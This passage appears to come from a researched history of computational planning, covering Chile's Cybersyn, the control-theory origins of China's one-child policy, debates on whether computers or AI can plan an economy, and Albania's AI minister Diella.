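Espejo and his students in Britain later rewrote Cyberstride for small computers, and several European companies and the office of Uruguay's president tried it. Espejo was impressed by the Uruguayan project as an information system, but found no sign that it had changed how the government was organised. His corporate clients could write their own software, and mostly wanted help understanding their organisations. The software and the organisational analysis could therefore each be useful alone, which Beer had doubted, but this is not evidence that together they could run an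 economy.

### Lessons for algorithmic regulation

In 2013 the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly proposed what he called "algorithmic regulation". A government would decide what outcome it wanted, measure results in real time, let algorithms adjust its actions, and check now and then that the algorithms were working. Medina points out that Chile had attempted the first three steps forty years earlier and lost its chance at the fourth. She draws five lessons:

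- The state can get engineers to design for purposes other than profit, as Allende's government did when it asked for a system that would involve workers.
- Old technology can be good enough. The telex machines were far less advanced than the American ARPANET, and they helped the government through a national strike.
- Decentralised control requires privacy. Governments should ask what data they need for a particular decision, instead of collecting everything they can.
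- People should be able to understand and democratically control the algorithms that govern them.
- Designers should think about institutions and people as well as machines. The Cybersyn team found that the technical problems were often the easiest.

The record supports the second and fifth lessons best. The case for the third is weaker than it looks. Medina writes that Cybersyn's design protected factories, because the government could step in only after a manager had failed to fix a problem in time. But in the routine that Benadof described, Corfo saw the results without that delay. In practice, the labour of typing numbers into a telex machine limited what the government could see, and modern sensors have removed that limit. A rule about who may see what, and when, needs somebody outside the government to enforce it.

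The fourth lesson is based more on a plan than on experience, since workers built few if any of the models. Medina also sees a danger in the plan, because once the software contained the workers' knowledge, a less friendly government could have used it without them.

The writer Evgeny Morozov had made a similar comparison in the *New Yorker* in 2014, presenting Cybersyn as a forerunner of big data. He thought the Chileans had got some of the politics right because they began with what citizens needed, whereas today's digital utopians tend to begin with a pitch to investors. This fairly describes what Allende asked for, but the factory workers whom the engineers ignored might have thought it too generous to the system that was built.

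## Control theory and China's one-child policy, 1978 to 2015

In 1978 Song Jian, a Chinese missile engineer, went to Europe on an academic visit and came home with a stack of papers on how to forecast a population with the kind of mathematics he used for rockets. Song had trained in the Soviet Union as a cybernetics specialist. He was a protégé of Qian Xuesen, Mao Zedong's science adviser, according to a review from *Science* in UCI School of Social Sciences' *Of Population Projections and Projectiles* (2010). Song gave the papers to a colleague, Li Guangyuan, who collected official figures and began running projections on a computer. The demographer Liang Zhongtang heard this story from Li and tells it in *「一胎化」政策形成的時代背景* (2009), an essay on the origins of the one-child policy.

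Unlike Chile's Cybersyn, Song's version of cybernetics had a target.

### Steering a population

Optimal control theory is a method for finding the best way to move a system from its current state to a chosen one. For a missile, the state is its position and speed, the control is the engine's thrust, and the objective might be to reach the target as soon as possible. In the early 1970s the Dutch mathematician Geert Jan Olsder and a co-author applied the theory to human populations, in a paper that Freakonomics' *The Academic Origins of China's One Child Policy* links to the Chinese policy. In their model the state is the number of people of each age, the control is the birth rate, and the objective is to reach a chosen age profile as quickly as possible. They wrote that the paper was "not concerned with the social and political problems" this would involve.

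A much simpler model works in steps of 25 years. It starts with a hypothetical country that in 1980 has 550 million people under 25, 300 million aged 25 to 49, and 150 million aged 50 to 74. Half of each group is female, and everyone dies at 75. Over the next 25 years, everyone moves up one group, and those who were under 25 in 1980 have all their children. At three births per woman, they have 550 × 3/2 = 825 million children, so the population in 2005 is 825 + 550 + 300 = 1,675 million.

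| Births per woman | 2005 (millions) | 2030 | 2055 | 2080 | Share aged 50 or over in 2080 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,675 | 2,613 | 3,919 | 5,878 | 21% |
| 2 | 1,400 | 1,650 | 1,650 | 1,650 | 33% |
| 1.5 | 1,263 | 1,272 | 954 | 715 | 43% |
| 1 | 1,125 | 963 | 481 | 241 | 57% |

At two births per woman, each couple only replaces itself, but the population still grows by 650 million because so many people in 1980 are young. The Chinese government was right to worry about this momentum.

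The forecasts for 2080 range from 241 million to almost 6 billion people solely because they assume different birth rates. In 1980, Song and Li published a projection that China's population would pass 3 billion by 2050 if women continued to have three children each. But the Chinese average had fallen from almost six to below three in about ten years, and the computer model could not predict whether the decline would continue.

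Optimal control works backwards from the desired result. Suppose a planner wants the imaginary country's population to settle at 700 million as soon as possible, but won't let the average fall below one birth per woman. One of the quickest ways is to have an average of one birth per woman in the first generation, about 1.7 in the second and two after that, which reaches the target in 2080. If the planner won't go below 1.5, it takes until 2105. These birth rates can be calculated, but only after somebody has chosen the target population and decided how few children people should have to accept.

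Every such route must end at about two births per woman, because otherwise the population keeps shrinking. Song derived an exact formula for this critical rate in the 1981 paper *On Stability Theory of Population Systems and Critical Fertility Rates of Women*. The rate depends on death rates, the ages at which women give birth and the ratio of boys to girls, and for China it was 2.17.

### Where 700 million came from

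Song's group claimed that China's ideal population in about 2080 was 700 million or less, and that reaching it would require a birth rate closer to one child per woman than two. *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy* (Whyte, Wang and Cai, 2015) traces the group's thinking to *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report for the Club of Rome that used a computer model to warn of worldwide collapse. In a 1981 calculation that took account of food and fresh water, the group put the ideal population below 680 million, according to Cai's Chinese article on ideal population sizes, *中国的国土最适宜的人口数量真是8亿吗?*.

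The simplest estimate of this kind divides what the country can supply by what each person should have. If farms can produce 350 million tons of grain a year and each person should have half a ton, including grain fed to livestock, there is enough for 700 million people. Halving the ration to a quarter of a ton raises that to 1.4 billion. The supply figure is a guess about farming a century ahead, and the ration is a judgement about how well people ought to live.

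Such guesses have a poor record. Cai recalls that the American biologist Raymond Pearl calculated in 1920 that the United States could support at most 197 million people, and it had 327 million by 2019. In 1993 a Chinese researcher estimated that China's farmland could support 1.72 billion. That is a billion more than Song's figure, though the two don't contradict each other, because Song's was an ideal and this was a maximum.

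According to the political scientist Tyrene White's *China's Population Policy In Historical Context* (2016), the government also wanted output per head to reach $1,000 by 2000, a target later reduced to $800, and scientists told the leadership that this meant keeping the population within 1.2 billion. If national output is $1.2 trillion, output per head is $1,000 with 1.2 billion people but $923 with 1.3 billion. This calculation assumes that the extra 100 million people produce nothing. That was nearly true for 2000, when anyone born after 1980 would still be under 21, but it makes no sense over the hundred years Song was planning for.

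Even the 1.2 billion ceiling did not require one child per couple. Liang points out that when Song and others redid the forecast with 1982 census data, a one-child rule gave a population of only 1.06 billion in 2000. China could have let every farming couple have two children and still met the target.

### What the objective ignored

A target for income per head counts each child as one more person to divide income among. A missile's engine produces the thrust its controller signals for, but the birth rate depends on the decisions of millions of families. The model gave no weight to parents who wanted a second child, or to what officials might have to do to stop them.

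The model also counted a family with one daughter the same as a family with one son, though the difference was enormous in the countryside. A daughter usually joined her husband's family when she married, so only a son could assure his parents of support in old age. The poorest villagers were those who had grown old without children.

Ageing was a different kind of omission, because a model that tracks people by age can predict it. In the small projection, the share of people aged 50 or over rises from 15 per cent to 43 per cent at 1.5 births per woman. Song's co-author Tian Xueyuan wrote about ageing in the *People's Daily* in March 1980. But the group defined its optimal population as a total, so a country of 700 million scored the same however old its people were.

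### Did the scientists decide?

The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh gives them the decisive role. In *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005), she calls Song the "scientific architect" of the strict one-child policy and argues that he persuaded China's leaders it was the only way out. Her publisher's summary of *Just One Child* goes further and says that a handful of aerospace engineers "hijacked" population policy. In *Science, Modernity, and the Making of China's One‐Child Policy* (2003), Greenhalgh also argues that the policy's core ideas came from Western science, although Americans tended to see it as simply the work of a repressive communist regime.

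There is good evidence that the projections impressed people. Greenhalgh, as reported by Marketplace (2010), said Song "wowed" the audience at important meetings. In December 1979, Liang attended a conference in Chengdu where Li Guangyuan won over the delegates by announcing that his computer could print a hundred-year forecast in under an hour. A year earlier, the organisers of a similar conference had let Li listen but not take part, because they could not see what an engineer had to do with demography.

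But Liang thinks the scientists arrived too late to have caused the policy:

- In February 1978 the premier, Hua Guofeng, promised to bring population growth below 1 per cent a year within three years.
- In June a committee under the vice-premier Chen Muhua met to find a way of doing this. Its report recommended one child per couple, or two at most, and the party leadership endorsed it in October.
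- In January 1979 a national meeting of birth-planning officials called for economic penalties for having a second child.
- In December 1979 Chen announced that the words "two at most" were gone.
- On 14 February 1980 Beijing's newspapers reported Song's projections for the first time.

Liang also cites letters from that February, including one from Qian Xuesen to Chen, as a sign that Chen had not known of Song's research before then. He suspects the idea came from Chen Yun, the party's senior economic planner, but his evidence is one ambiguous sentence in another official's letter.

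Liang's dates make it very unlikely that Song invented the policy, but he may still have made it stricter and harder to oppose. In 1979 Liu Zheng, then China's most influential demographer, and two colleagues proposed banning third births and encouraging couples to stop at one, which left room for a second child. If China needed a birth rate near one child per woman, as Song claimed, their proposal was not enough. Most likely, politicians chose the limit to meet a growth target and the scientists then gave them a reason that few people could check, much as New York's officials used RAND's models to defend fire-station closures. Whyte and colleagues caution that the record of how the leaders decided is still unclear.

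On 25 September 1980 the party's Central Committee published an open letter asking members of the party and its youth league to have only one child. The letter defended the policy as essential to escaping poverty. Officially, the leadership only ever "advocated" a single child, but local officials made it compulsory. Liang notes that Beijing sometimes criticised their rough methods but never told them to stop.

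### Quotas for babies

In 1957 Mao complained that China planned its production of cloth, tables and steel but not of people. By the 1970s China was planning births too, and village officials had to meet birth quotas as well as grain quotas. Under that decade's "later, longer, fewer" campaign, officials told people to marry later, leave longer gaps between births and stop at two children in the cities or three in the countryside. They kept records of women's menstrual cycles and pressed women with unauthorised pregnancies to have abortions. The average number of births per woman fell from close to six in 1970 to 2.7 or 2.8 by the end of the decade.

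Enforcement became much harsher under the one-child policy. In 1983 alone, doctors performed 20.7 million sterilisations and 14.4 million abortions. Some officials destroyed the houses of families who resisted, or detained the grandparents until a pregnant woman gave in. Officials also filled their sterilisation quotas partly with women who had finished having children years earlier and were already using reliable contraception, so these operations prevented hardly any births.

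The birth rate had been falling, but it rose in 1981 and 1982 and then fluctuated for most of the decade. Ma, a Chinese demographer who advised the government's family planning commission, judged that the tightening of 1980 had backfired. One reason was that officials had stopped enforcing late marriage. A new marriage law in 1980 also made it easier to marry young, and the average age at first marriage fell by about two years. Whyte and colleagues report that earlier marriage accounted for at least 16 per cent of the rise in 1981.

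After reports of widespread infanticide of girls, the government decided in 1984 to let rural couples have a second child if their first was a daughter. Parents who wanted a son increasingly turned to sex-selective abortion. Around 1990 the government introduced a "one-veto rule", under which an official who missed the birth target could lose a promotion or a job, however well the local economy was doing. Many village officials, who wanted sons themselves, reported false numbers to protect their neighbours.

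### The 400 million births

The Chinese government has long claimed that the policy prevented 400 million births. The figure began as 338 million, in a study that the national birth-planning commission sponsored in the late 1990s. According to Whyte and colleagues, the researchers drew a straight line through China's birth rates in 1950 (37.0 per thousand people) and 1970 (33.4), extended it to 28.4 in 1998, and counted the gap between the line and the actual births since 1970 as births prevented. Officials later moved the starting date to 1980 and raised the total to 400 million.

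The straight-line projection was a poor estimate of what would have happened otherwise. Sixteen other countries with similar birth rates in 1970 and no compulsory birth control averaged 22.0 births per thousand people by 1998. China's economy also grew faster than theirs, which would probably have lowered its birth rate further. Most of the fall in China's birth rate came before 1980, so the one-child policy could not have caused most of it.

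The American demographer Daniel Goodkind revived the 400 million figure in 2017. His projections assume that without the policy, births per woman would have jumped from 2.8 in 1979 to 4.0 in 1980. He told *Science* ("Analysis of China's one-child policy sparks uproar", 2017) that couples could by then marry earlier and would have made up for postponed births. Critics called this a "numbers game". Some rebound is plausible, since earlier marriage did raise the birth rate in 1981, but a jump of that size would have undone more than a third of the decade's decline in one year.

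The estimate of births prevented depends heavily on this assumption. If women have 1.5 births each, the small projection gives 413 million births in the first 25 years. The policy then prevented 138 million births if women would otherwise have had two each, and 413 million if they would have had three.

Whyte and colleagues believe that coercion was the main cause of the steep fall in fertility in the 1970s. They argue that the stricter rule after 1980 did terrible harm while adding little to what the earlier campaign and economic growth would have achieved.

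### Thirty-five years to change course

Some leaders had doubts almost immediately. In September 1981 the party's secretariat considered letting all rural couples have two children. That December it consulted the provincial party chiefs, and none favoured relaxing the rule. The leadership settled for a vague exception for rural families with "real difficulties", which many provinces interpreted as narrowly as they could. Liang estimates that it took until about 1992 for the whole country to let rural couples with a daughter have a second child.

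The policy's scientific reputation protected it at first. Song became head of the State Science and Technology Commission, and the publisher's description of him in *Population System Control* mentions a 1987 international award for mathematical modelling. Anyone who disputed his conclusions was also challenging a very senior official. In *The End of China's One-Child Policy*, Wang, Gu and Cai (2016) blame part of the academic community for misinforming the government, and think the policy change came at least a decade late.

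Science alone cannot explain the delay. By the mid-1990s leading Chinese demographers were openly criticising the idea that "fewer births is everything", but the government reaffirmed the policy in 2000 and wrote it into law in 2001. By then a large bureaucracy enforced the birth limits, and hundreds of thousands of officials had built careers on meeting them. The commission that ran the policy had also sponsored the study of how well it was working.

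False reporting made matters worse. When a survey suggested in 1995 that fertility had dropped to 1.4 births per woman, many demographers did not believe it because they knew that villages hid births. Their doubts were reasonable, but probably made it easier to keep treating high fertility as the danger.

Ordinary people had no public way to challenge the rule. They fled their villages until the baby was born, bribed officials, paid fines and occasionally attacked the enforcers. These acts helped some families keep a child but could not change the law, and the central government could not learn from a hidden birth why the parents wanted the child.

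Pressure for change came mainly from experts and the growing cost of an ageing population. In 2012 the demographer Zeng Yi called for a universal two-child policy in *建议尽快实行"普遍允许二孩与提倡适当晚育"政策*, and a think tank that advises the government recommended phasing out the one-child limit by 2015. Tyrene White credits the think tank's report with preparing the way for a partial relaxation in 2013. In October 2015 the party announced that all couples could have two children from the start of 2016, and in 2021 it raised the limit to three.

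Births kept falling anyway, from 9.54 million in 2024 to 7.92 million in 2025, according to Global Times' *Nine provincial-level regions in China post birth rates above 7‰ in 2025* (2026). Deaths reached 11.31 million in 2025, and the population shrank by 3.39 million to 1.405 billion. The business news outlet Yicai reports in *中国人口出生率再次回落，新生男孩仍比女孩多* (2026) that 15.9 per cent of people were 65 or older, and that 111.5 boys were born for every 100 girls, above the normal range of 103 to 107.

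Decades of birth limits left China with fewer women to become mothers today, so Tangermann (2026) is partly right to call the low birth rate a crisis of China's own making in *China Has Screwed Up Really, Really Badly*. But China's birth rate would probably have been low even without a one-child rule, since its East Asian neighbours never imposed one and also have very low birth rates.

The government now wants more births. Reuters' *China aims to stabilise number of new births with policy support* (2026) reported in October that the government hoped to stop the decline in births. Childcare subsidies had reached 25 million people by July 2026. The sociologist Wang Feng says that, judging by other countries, such payments have "almost no effect". Official figures for births in 2026 are not due until early 2027.

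## Whether AI can plan an economy, 1967 to 2026

Long before Song Jian's group forecast China's population by computer, Oskar Lange had concluded that computers could perform many of a market's functions. In 1936 he had proposed that a planning board find prices by trial and error. In "The Computer and the Market", published in 1967 after his death, his answer to Hayek was "so what's the trouble?" He wrote that a computer could solve the equations "in less than a second", and he described the market as "a computing device of the preelectronic age".

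Lange had a good point about the drawbacks of trial and error. In the earlier coal example, the board set the price too high at first, and the mines dug coal that nobody bought. Every price change also makes some people richer and others poorer, and Lange expected the losers to resist. A computer can run the same trials without changing anyone's income, and the board can then announce only the final price.

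But the computer can do this only if it is given data on how much coal every user would buy at each price. The board of 1936 did not need to know this, so Lange's new answer to Hayek gave up the best feature of his old one. He partly recognised this, writing that forecasts for consumer goods would still have to be "confirmed by the actual working of the market". He also accepted that some economic processes might be too complex for any computer.

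Lange thought computers would be most useful for long-term investment, because current prices reflect current goods and incomes, which investment changes. His example was the television industry, which created the demand for sets. But in 1930, neither a planner nor a private investor could have looked up the future demand for televisions.

### Prices in hours of work

Cottrell and Cockshott (1993), in *Calculation, Complexity And Planning*, revived an idea that Mises had dismissed, which was to measure costs in hours of labour. They count the hours in a product's materials as well as the hours spent making it. Suppose that a ton of steel takes 10 hours of work and 2 tons of coal, while a ton of coal takes 4 hours of work and 0.1 tons of steel. If *s* and *c* are the total hours in a ton of each,

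*s* = 10 + 2*c*

*c* = 4 + 0.1*s*

The solution is 22.5 hours for steel and 6.25 for coal.

Workers would receive certificates for the hours they worked, less a tax to pay for investment, public services and people unable to work. Shops would cancel the certificates when people spent them. The certificates resemble the Technocrats' energy certificates, but shop prices could change. If boots that took 10 hours to make were scarce, their price might rise to 14 hours, and the planners would make more. If umbrella stands that also took 10 hours sold for only 6, the planners would make fewer. Voters would decide how much labour went to investment, public services and personal consumption.

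Cottrell and Cockshott did not want to reduce every decision to one number. They mention a proposed tidal barrage across the Severn, in Britain. Critics objected that the government's assessment discounted future benefits so heavily that almost free electricity in thirty years' time hardly counted. Like Neurath, Cottrell and Cockshott thought such choices called for judgement.

They also estimated how long the labour calculation would take for 10 million products on a supercomputer of the mid-1980s:

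| Method | Steps | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Solve exactly, as if any product might need any other | 10²¹ | 1.5 million years |
| Start with a guess and improve it 20 times | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 3 years |
| Do the same, but skip the inputs a product doesn't use | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 17 minutes |

The last method is so much faster because the data are sparse, meaning most possible entries are zero. A blanket needs wool and coal but no aircraft tyres. If each product uses about 100 others, the computer can ignore almost all of the 10 million. Cottrell and Cockshott concluded that countries were rejecting socialism "at the very moment when it was becoming a real possibility".

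### A thousand years for one plan

*In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012), by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, argued that a real plan would be far larger. The Soviet Union had about 12 million distinct products in 1983. A winter coat in Smolensk is no use to somebody in Moscow, so a plan that covers transport must list each product separately in each place. With only 1,000 places, that makes 12 billion quantities to choose.

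The best methods known at the time had a guaranteed computing time that grew roughly as *n*^3.5, where *n* is the number of quantities. Making a plan 1,000 times larger therefore multiplies the time by 1,000^3.5, or about 30 billion. Shalizi generously assumed that a computer could plan 12 million quantities in one second. Planning 12 billion would then take about 30 billion seconds, or about a thousand years. He added that finding only the shadow prices would be no easier, and that accepting a less exact answer would save little time.

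Shalizi's thousand years and Cottrell and Cockshott's 17 minutes are so far apart because they are estimates for different problems. Shalizi's reply to critics, *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* (2012), discusses a fast algorithm from Cockshott's *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning*. The algorithm starts with a list of the goods wanted and one method of making each, and adds up the materials required. It does not decide whether a mill should make its blankets with 10 tons of coal or with 4. Linear programming makes that choice for every product at once, which is why it takes longer. Shalizi was right that adding up a plan is much easier than choosing one. Planners could not make that choice well using labour hours alone, as Mises had objected.

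Shalizi estimated that computers would need about half a century to become 30 billion times faster. Better methods made much of that wait unnecessary. *Distributed Linear Programming on GPU Clusters at Extreme Scale* (Deza, Dey and Van Hentenryck, 2026) reports solving a problem with 1.185 billion variables in 9.9 minutes on eight graphics processors. It also reports solving problems with up to 13.6 billion variables, more than Shalizi's 12 billion.

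*Beyond Single-GPU* (2026) explains that the older methods need too much memory for such problems and are hard to divide among many processors. The newer methods keep a trial plan and a trial set of shadow prices, and repeatedly use each to correct the other. The computer expands any activity that looks profitable at the current prices, and raises the price of anything the plan uses too much of. This is much like Lange's trial and error.

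None of these problems was a national economy. Size is also not the only difficulty, since Deza and colleagues could not solve one of the eleven problems in a standard test set. If Shalizi's plan also had to specify the week in which each good was needed, it would contain more than 600 billion quantities. The computing objection is still much weaker than it was fourteen years ago, and critics can no longer dismiss a planner just because an economy has too many products.

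Fixed costs are harder to handle. Linear programming assumes that half the output takes half the inputs, but a half-empty flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk costs almost as much as a full one, and a planner can't schedule half a flight. Shalizi pointed out that no general method solves large problems of this kind quickly. But fixed costs are a problem for markets too, because they tend to produce monopolies.

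### How many towels are worth a coat

Shalizi's other objection is that before the computer can start, somebody must decide how many towels are worth one coat, and likewise for every other good. More computing power does not remove the need for this choice, and neither did Kantorovich's fixed proportions.

Nobody has a considered opinion on each of 12 billion quantities. Citizens could vote on a summary, such as 5 per cent more clothing and 2 per cent less furniture, but officials or software would then decide which clothes to make and which towns would get them. Those decisions would also favour some people over others. Voters might get exactly what they asked for and dislike it, so they would need a way to tell producers, which Shalizi credited markets with providing.

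*Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* (Samothrakis, 2020) avoids some of these difficulties by planning only necessities and leaving the rest to the market. Each citizen would have a consumption profile, factories would report their needs daily, and a computer would revise the plan every night. It would score each plan by its worst-met need, much like the planner who minimised the longest distance to an ambulance. In simulations, an ordinary computer could plan 50,000 industrial goods and 5,000 final ones.

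Samothrakis calls Hayek's objection "still very valid", but considers it weak for food, shelter and electricity, because most people give these a high priority and their habits change slowly. That seems reasonable. The assumption that everyone involved has an interest in cooperating is less convincing. The plan relies on asking a factory manager how much milk it takes to make a pound of cheese, and a manager who wants spare milk has good reason to exaggerate.

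### Tax rates for simulated workers

Some researchers have used AI to design a single policy instead of a whole plan. In 2020 a team at the software company Salesforce trained a system called the AI Economist to set income taxes in a small simulated economy. Its workers gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses for money, and some earn much more per house than others. The workers learn to earn money without too much effort, while the tax system learns to maximise output multiplied by a measure of equality from 0 to 1.

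The researchers chose to calculate the score by multiplying output by equality. If output is 1,000 and equality is 0.4, the score is 400. A tax that cuts output to 900 but raises equality to 0.5 increases the score to 450, so the system selects it. A system designed to maximise output alone would reject the same tax.

The learned taxes scored 16 per cent better than taxes set by the economist Emmanuel Saez's well-known method. The simulated workers also learned to pay less tax by moving income between tax periods, although nobody had programmed them to. When the team recruited people online to play a simpler version, the learned tax did only about as well as Saez's on the original score, but better on a measure that gave more weight to the poor. People also obstructed each other more than the simulated workers had.

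In 2022 researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used an AI system to look for the rule for sharing money that would win the most votes from players in a game. Four players with different numbers of coins decided how much to put into a common fund, which grew by 60 per cent before a rule divided it among them. The system practised on simulated players modelled on people who had played earlier.

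The AI's rule rewarded players roughly according to the share of their own coins they gave. For example, if one player gives 5 coins out of 10 and another gives 2 out of 2, the fund grows from 7 coins to 11.2. Splitting it in proportion to the coins given would return 8 to the richer player and 3.2 to the poorer one, while splitting it in proportion to the share given would return about 3.7 and 7.5. In votes by real players, a majority preferred the AI's rule to several that people had designed, including equal division.

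The players had more influence here than the workers in the tax simulation, but the researchers still chose the game and decided that a majority should win. When one player starts richer than the other three, a rule can win the vote by pleasing those three. The players also could not hide their coins, so the game left out a problem that real tax collectors face.

A 2025 successor called the LLM Economist used language models to play up to 100 workers, with incomes and backgrounds based on American census data. Another model set their taxes and achieved higher total welfare, as the researchers defined it, than Saez's method did. We do not know whether real people would respond to these taxes as the simulated workers did.

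### A planner that won every time

*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) compares a central planner with two kinds of market in a much broader simulation. Each simulated economy has 150 industries, ten regions, seven groups of people and 140 firms. The planner's information about demand is off by about 3 per cent on average. It calculates what every industry must produce, including materials for other industries, and gives priority to essential goods. In the markets, firms and prices adjust over ten rounds, and households buy less of a good when its price rises. One of the markets has extra protection against shortages.

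The program scores the results on eleven kinds of loss, including shortages, inequality, pollution, corruption and violations of rights, so lower scores are better. The programmer chose the list, and random draws set the weights, with some extra weight for essential goods and rights.

| | Planner | Ordinary market | Protected market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss in 10 training economies | 0.102 | 0.307 | 0.268 |
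| Average loss in 5 test economies | 0.110 | 0.313 | 0.270 |
| Average loss in 100 further economies | 0.133 | 0.333 | 0.287 |
| Essential demand unmet in a fuel crisis | 8% | 78% | 67% |

The planner won in every economy. A search for conditions that would make it lose also failed, though the search took only 18 steps for each of five types of economy. Fernández Salguero nevertheless denies that the test shows planning to be better, because the program favours the planner in several ways:

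- It assigns firms to industries at random, so about 150 × (149/150)^140, or 59, of the industries can expect to have no firm. In one economy that Fernández Salguero checked, 61 had none. No new firm could enter them, however high the price rose.
- The planner knows which industries supply which others. Firms in the markets do not buy materials from each other at all, so the two sides are not using the same technology.
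- The program counts everything the planner produces as available to consumers. In the earlier coal and steel example, this would mean counting all 137.5 tons of steel towards the 100 tons wanted, although the mines need 37.5 of them.
- The planner has a rule for raising the supply of essential goods towards 94 per cent of demand. The markets have no rationing or emergency purchasing.
- The program sets the planner's violations of rights to zero, so no test could catch it abusing anyone.

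The empty industries alone could explain much of the markets' poor performance. Most of the test economies were also of the same types as the training economies, so they show little about how the planner would handle an unfamiliar kind of crisis.

A separate experiment tested whether people gained by exaggerating their needs. They did not, because the program caught 91 per cent of the lies and penalized them heavily. But its auditors had independent information that nobody could corrupt, which Soviet auditors lacked.

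In the paper's simulation, regions supply information to the planner but have no budgets and cannot negotiate or appeal. Despite its title, the paper therefore does not test polycentric planning, in which many partly independent bodies make their own decisions and settle conflicts between them. Fernández Salguero proposes a new version in which planners and firms share the same technology, new firms can enter, and an independent team designs some of the tests. Until someone runs that version, the planner's perfect record mostly reflects how the program was written.

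### Can AI collect what people know?

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that AI weakens two of Hayek's reasons for leaving decisions to the person on the spot: local knowledge is hard to pass on, and nobody at the centre could process all of it.

They use the example of a chain of cafés. A local manager knows what the neighbourhood likes to eat, and if headquarters cannot obtain this knowledge, the manager should own the ovens too. A manager who owns the ovens can still benefit from knowing local tastes after a quarrel with headquarters, and so has more reason to study them. But if AI can extract the knowledge from sales records or by observing skilled workers, headquarters can own both the knowledge and the ovens, and coordinate all the cafés.

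In their model, headquarters can process information from *K* of its *N* cafés. Coordination multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort by λ, and α is the fraction of the uncoordinated value that the manager could produce without headquarters. Central ownership is certain to be better if

λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

With 100 cafés and an α of 0.2, a headquarters that can process only 50 cafés needs coordination to multiply the value of effort by more than 2.4. If AI lets it process all 100, a factor of just over 1.2 is enough.

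Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also give examples from business. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used software at its headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Walmart's central managers decided what each store would stock. The four largest firms' share of American retail sales rose from less than 15 per cent in the 1970s to more than 40 per cent.

These are good examples of companies centralising decisions that local managers used to make. They are weaker evidence about planning an economy because, like the large firms Coase described, these companies had market prices to guide them. Their customers could also go to another shop if the software was wrong.

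Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that some decisions may stay local, for example where unusual cases leave little data or where the law requires a human decision. They expect these exceptions to matter less as AI improves. They also warn that people may invest less in their own skills when decisions move to the centre, and that concentrated economic power can become political power.

Economists in Hayek's tradition reply that much of the knowledge does not exist until people trade. Peter Boettke and Rosolino Candela have made this argument against "technosocialism", the hope that better computers could replace markets. *The Algorithmic Calculation Problem*, a 2026 preprint, applies it to foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data. These models learn patterns from economies that markets have already organised. According to the preprint, data from an economy without markets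 would not show opportunity costs (what each resource would be worth in its best alternative use), because "only competitive bidding reveals" them.

A planner can sometimes find opportunity costs without bidding. Kantorovich's method did so for table parts, but only because the planner already knew what the machines could do. The argument that bidding is necessary is much stronger for products that nobody has tried, because even an AI system would have to offer them to customers to learn what people would give up for them.

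The preprint also reports that, among 127 AI companies between 2022 and 2024, reliance on an outside provider's AI model and frequent changes of direction helped to predict which survived. This may be useful to investors, but the analysis does not test whether a planner could have obtained the same knowledge another way.

### Power stations and kidneys

Shalizi thought planning worked when planners had good data, a clear objective and a problem of limited size. Optimizers already do important work under these conditions.

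The operator of an electricity grid must match supply to demand at every moment. Suppose it needs 900 megawatts and can use 300 from a dam at $10 per megawatt-hour, 400 from a coal plant at $30 and 500 from a gas plant at $50. The cheapest plan uses all the hydro and coal and 200 megawatts of gas. The shadow price of electricity is then $50, the cost of one more megawatt-hour. Real operators must also account for the limits of power lines and how fast plants can change output. The energy-modelling company PSR describes a 24-hour problem with 1.42 million variables and 757,000 constraints.

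A legislature can decide what pollution is worth, so the grid operator doesn't have to. If the legislature adds a charge of $40 per megawatt-hour for coal and $15 for gas, coal costs $70 and gas $65. The same program will then run the gas plant at full power and take only 100 megawatts from coal. Engineers can see quickly whether the plan works, because the grid's frequency drifts when supply and demand do not match.

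People still game these systems. In 2000 and 2001, Enron and other traders exploited the rules of California's new electricity market, sometimes collecting payments for relieving congestion when they had only pretended to do so. Federal regulators imposed price limits in 2001, and the grid operator later redesigned the market. People had the authority to change the rules, which the optimizer could not have fixed itself.

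Kidney exchanges use optimization to help patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them. If patient A can use B's donor and B can use A's, they can swap donors. But suppose A could also swap with C, and B with D. Swapping A with B gives two people a kidney and leaves C and D waiting, while the other two swaps give all four a kidney. A computer can find the best combination among hundreds of pairs.

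Even in kidney exchange, someone has to decide what the program should aim for besides the number of transplants. A program that maximized only that number might repeatedly pass over hard-to-match patients, so transplant authorities can give them extra weight. Doctors check each match, patients and donors can refuse, and the hospital finds out whether the kidney works. Hospitals have sometimes matched their easiest patient-donor pairs themselves and sent only the difficult ones to an exchange, which leaves fewer possible swaps for other hospitals' patients. An exchange can respond by rewarding hospitals that contribute easy pairs.

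The grid operator can take the price of gas from a market, and the kidney exchange can leave hospital spending to a legislature. A planner for the whole economy would have to determine both itself.

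## Proposals to hand government to AI, and Albania's AI minister, 2025 to 2026

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, gave a cabinet post to a computer program. Diella, whose name means "sun", had started the year as an assistant on the government's website, helping people get official documents. Rama now wanted it to take over awarding state contracts, and promised that this would make public tenders free of corruption. The job seems a little like matching kidneys to patients, since the bids are on file and the rules are written down, and a program can't benefit from a bribe.

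### Albania's minister for tenders

A few AI "politicians" preceded Diella, Albania's AI minister. AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* describes SAM, a chatbot from New Zealand whose makers promised "true representation" of people's wishes. Posts on its social media accounts stopped in March 2018. In 2023 a British lawyer, Andrew Gray, stood for parliament as an "AI-powered" candidate who would follow opinions gathered by a program called Polis. Unlike SAM and Gray, Diella took office, at least on paper. Nikolic, in *Democracy Meets AI*, calls Diella the first AI system that any country has formally appointed as a minister of state for AI.

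The decree behind the appointment made Rama responsible for setting up and running Diella, so an elected politician kept the legal authority. Rama soon joked that Diella was "pregnant with 83 children", meaning digital assistants for members of parliament. The state agency that had built Diella later came under investigation for alleged bid-rigging. In September 2026, a year after the appointment, a minister still spoke of AI entering procurement the following autumn. In November the government said that people would keep making the decisions.

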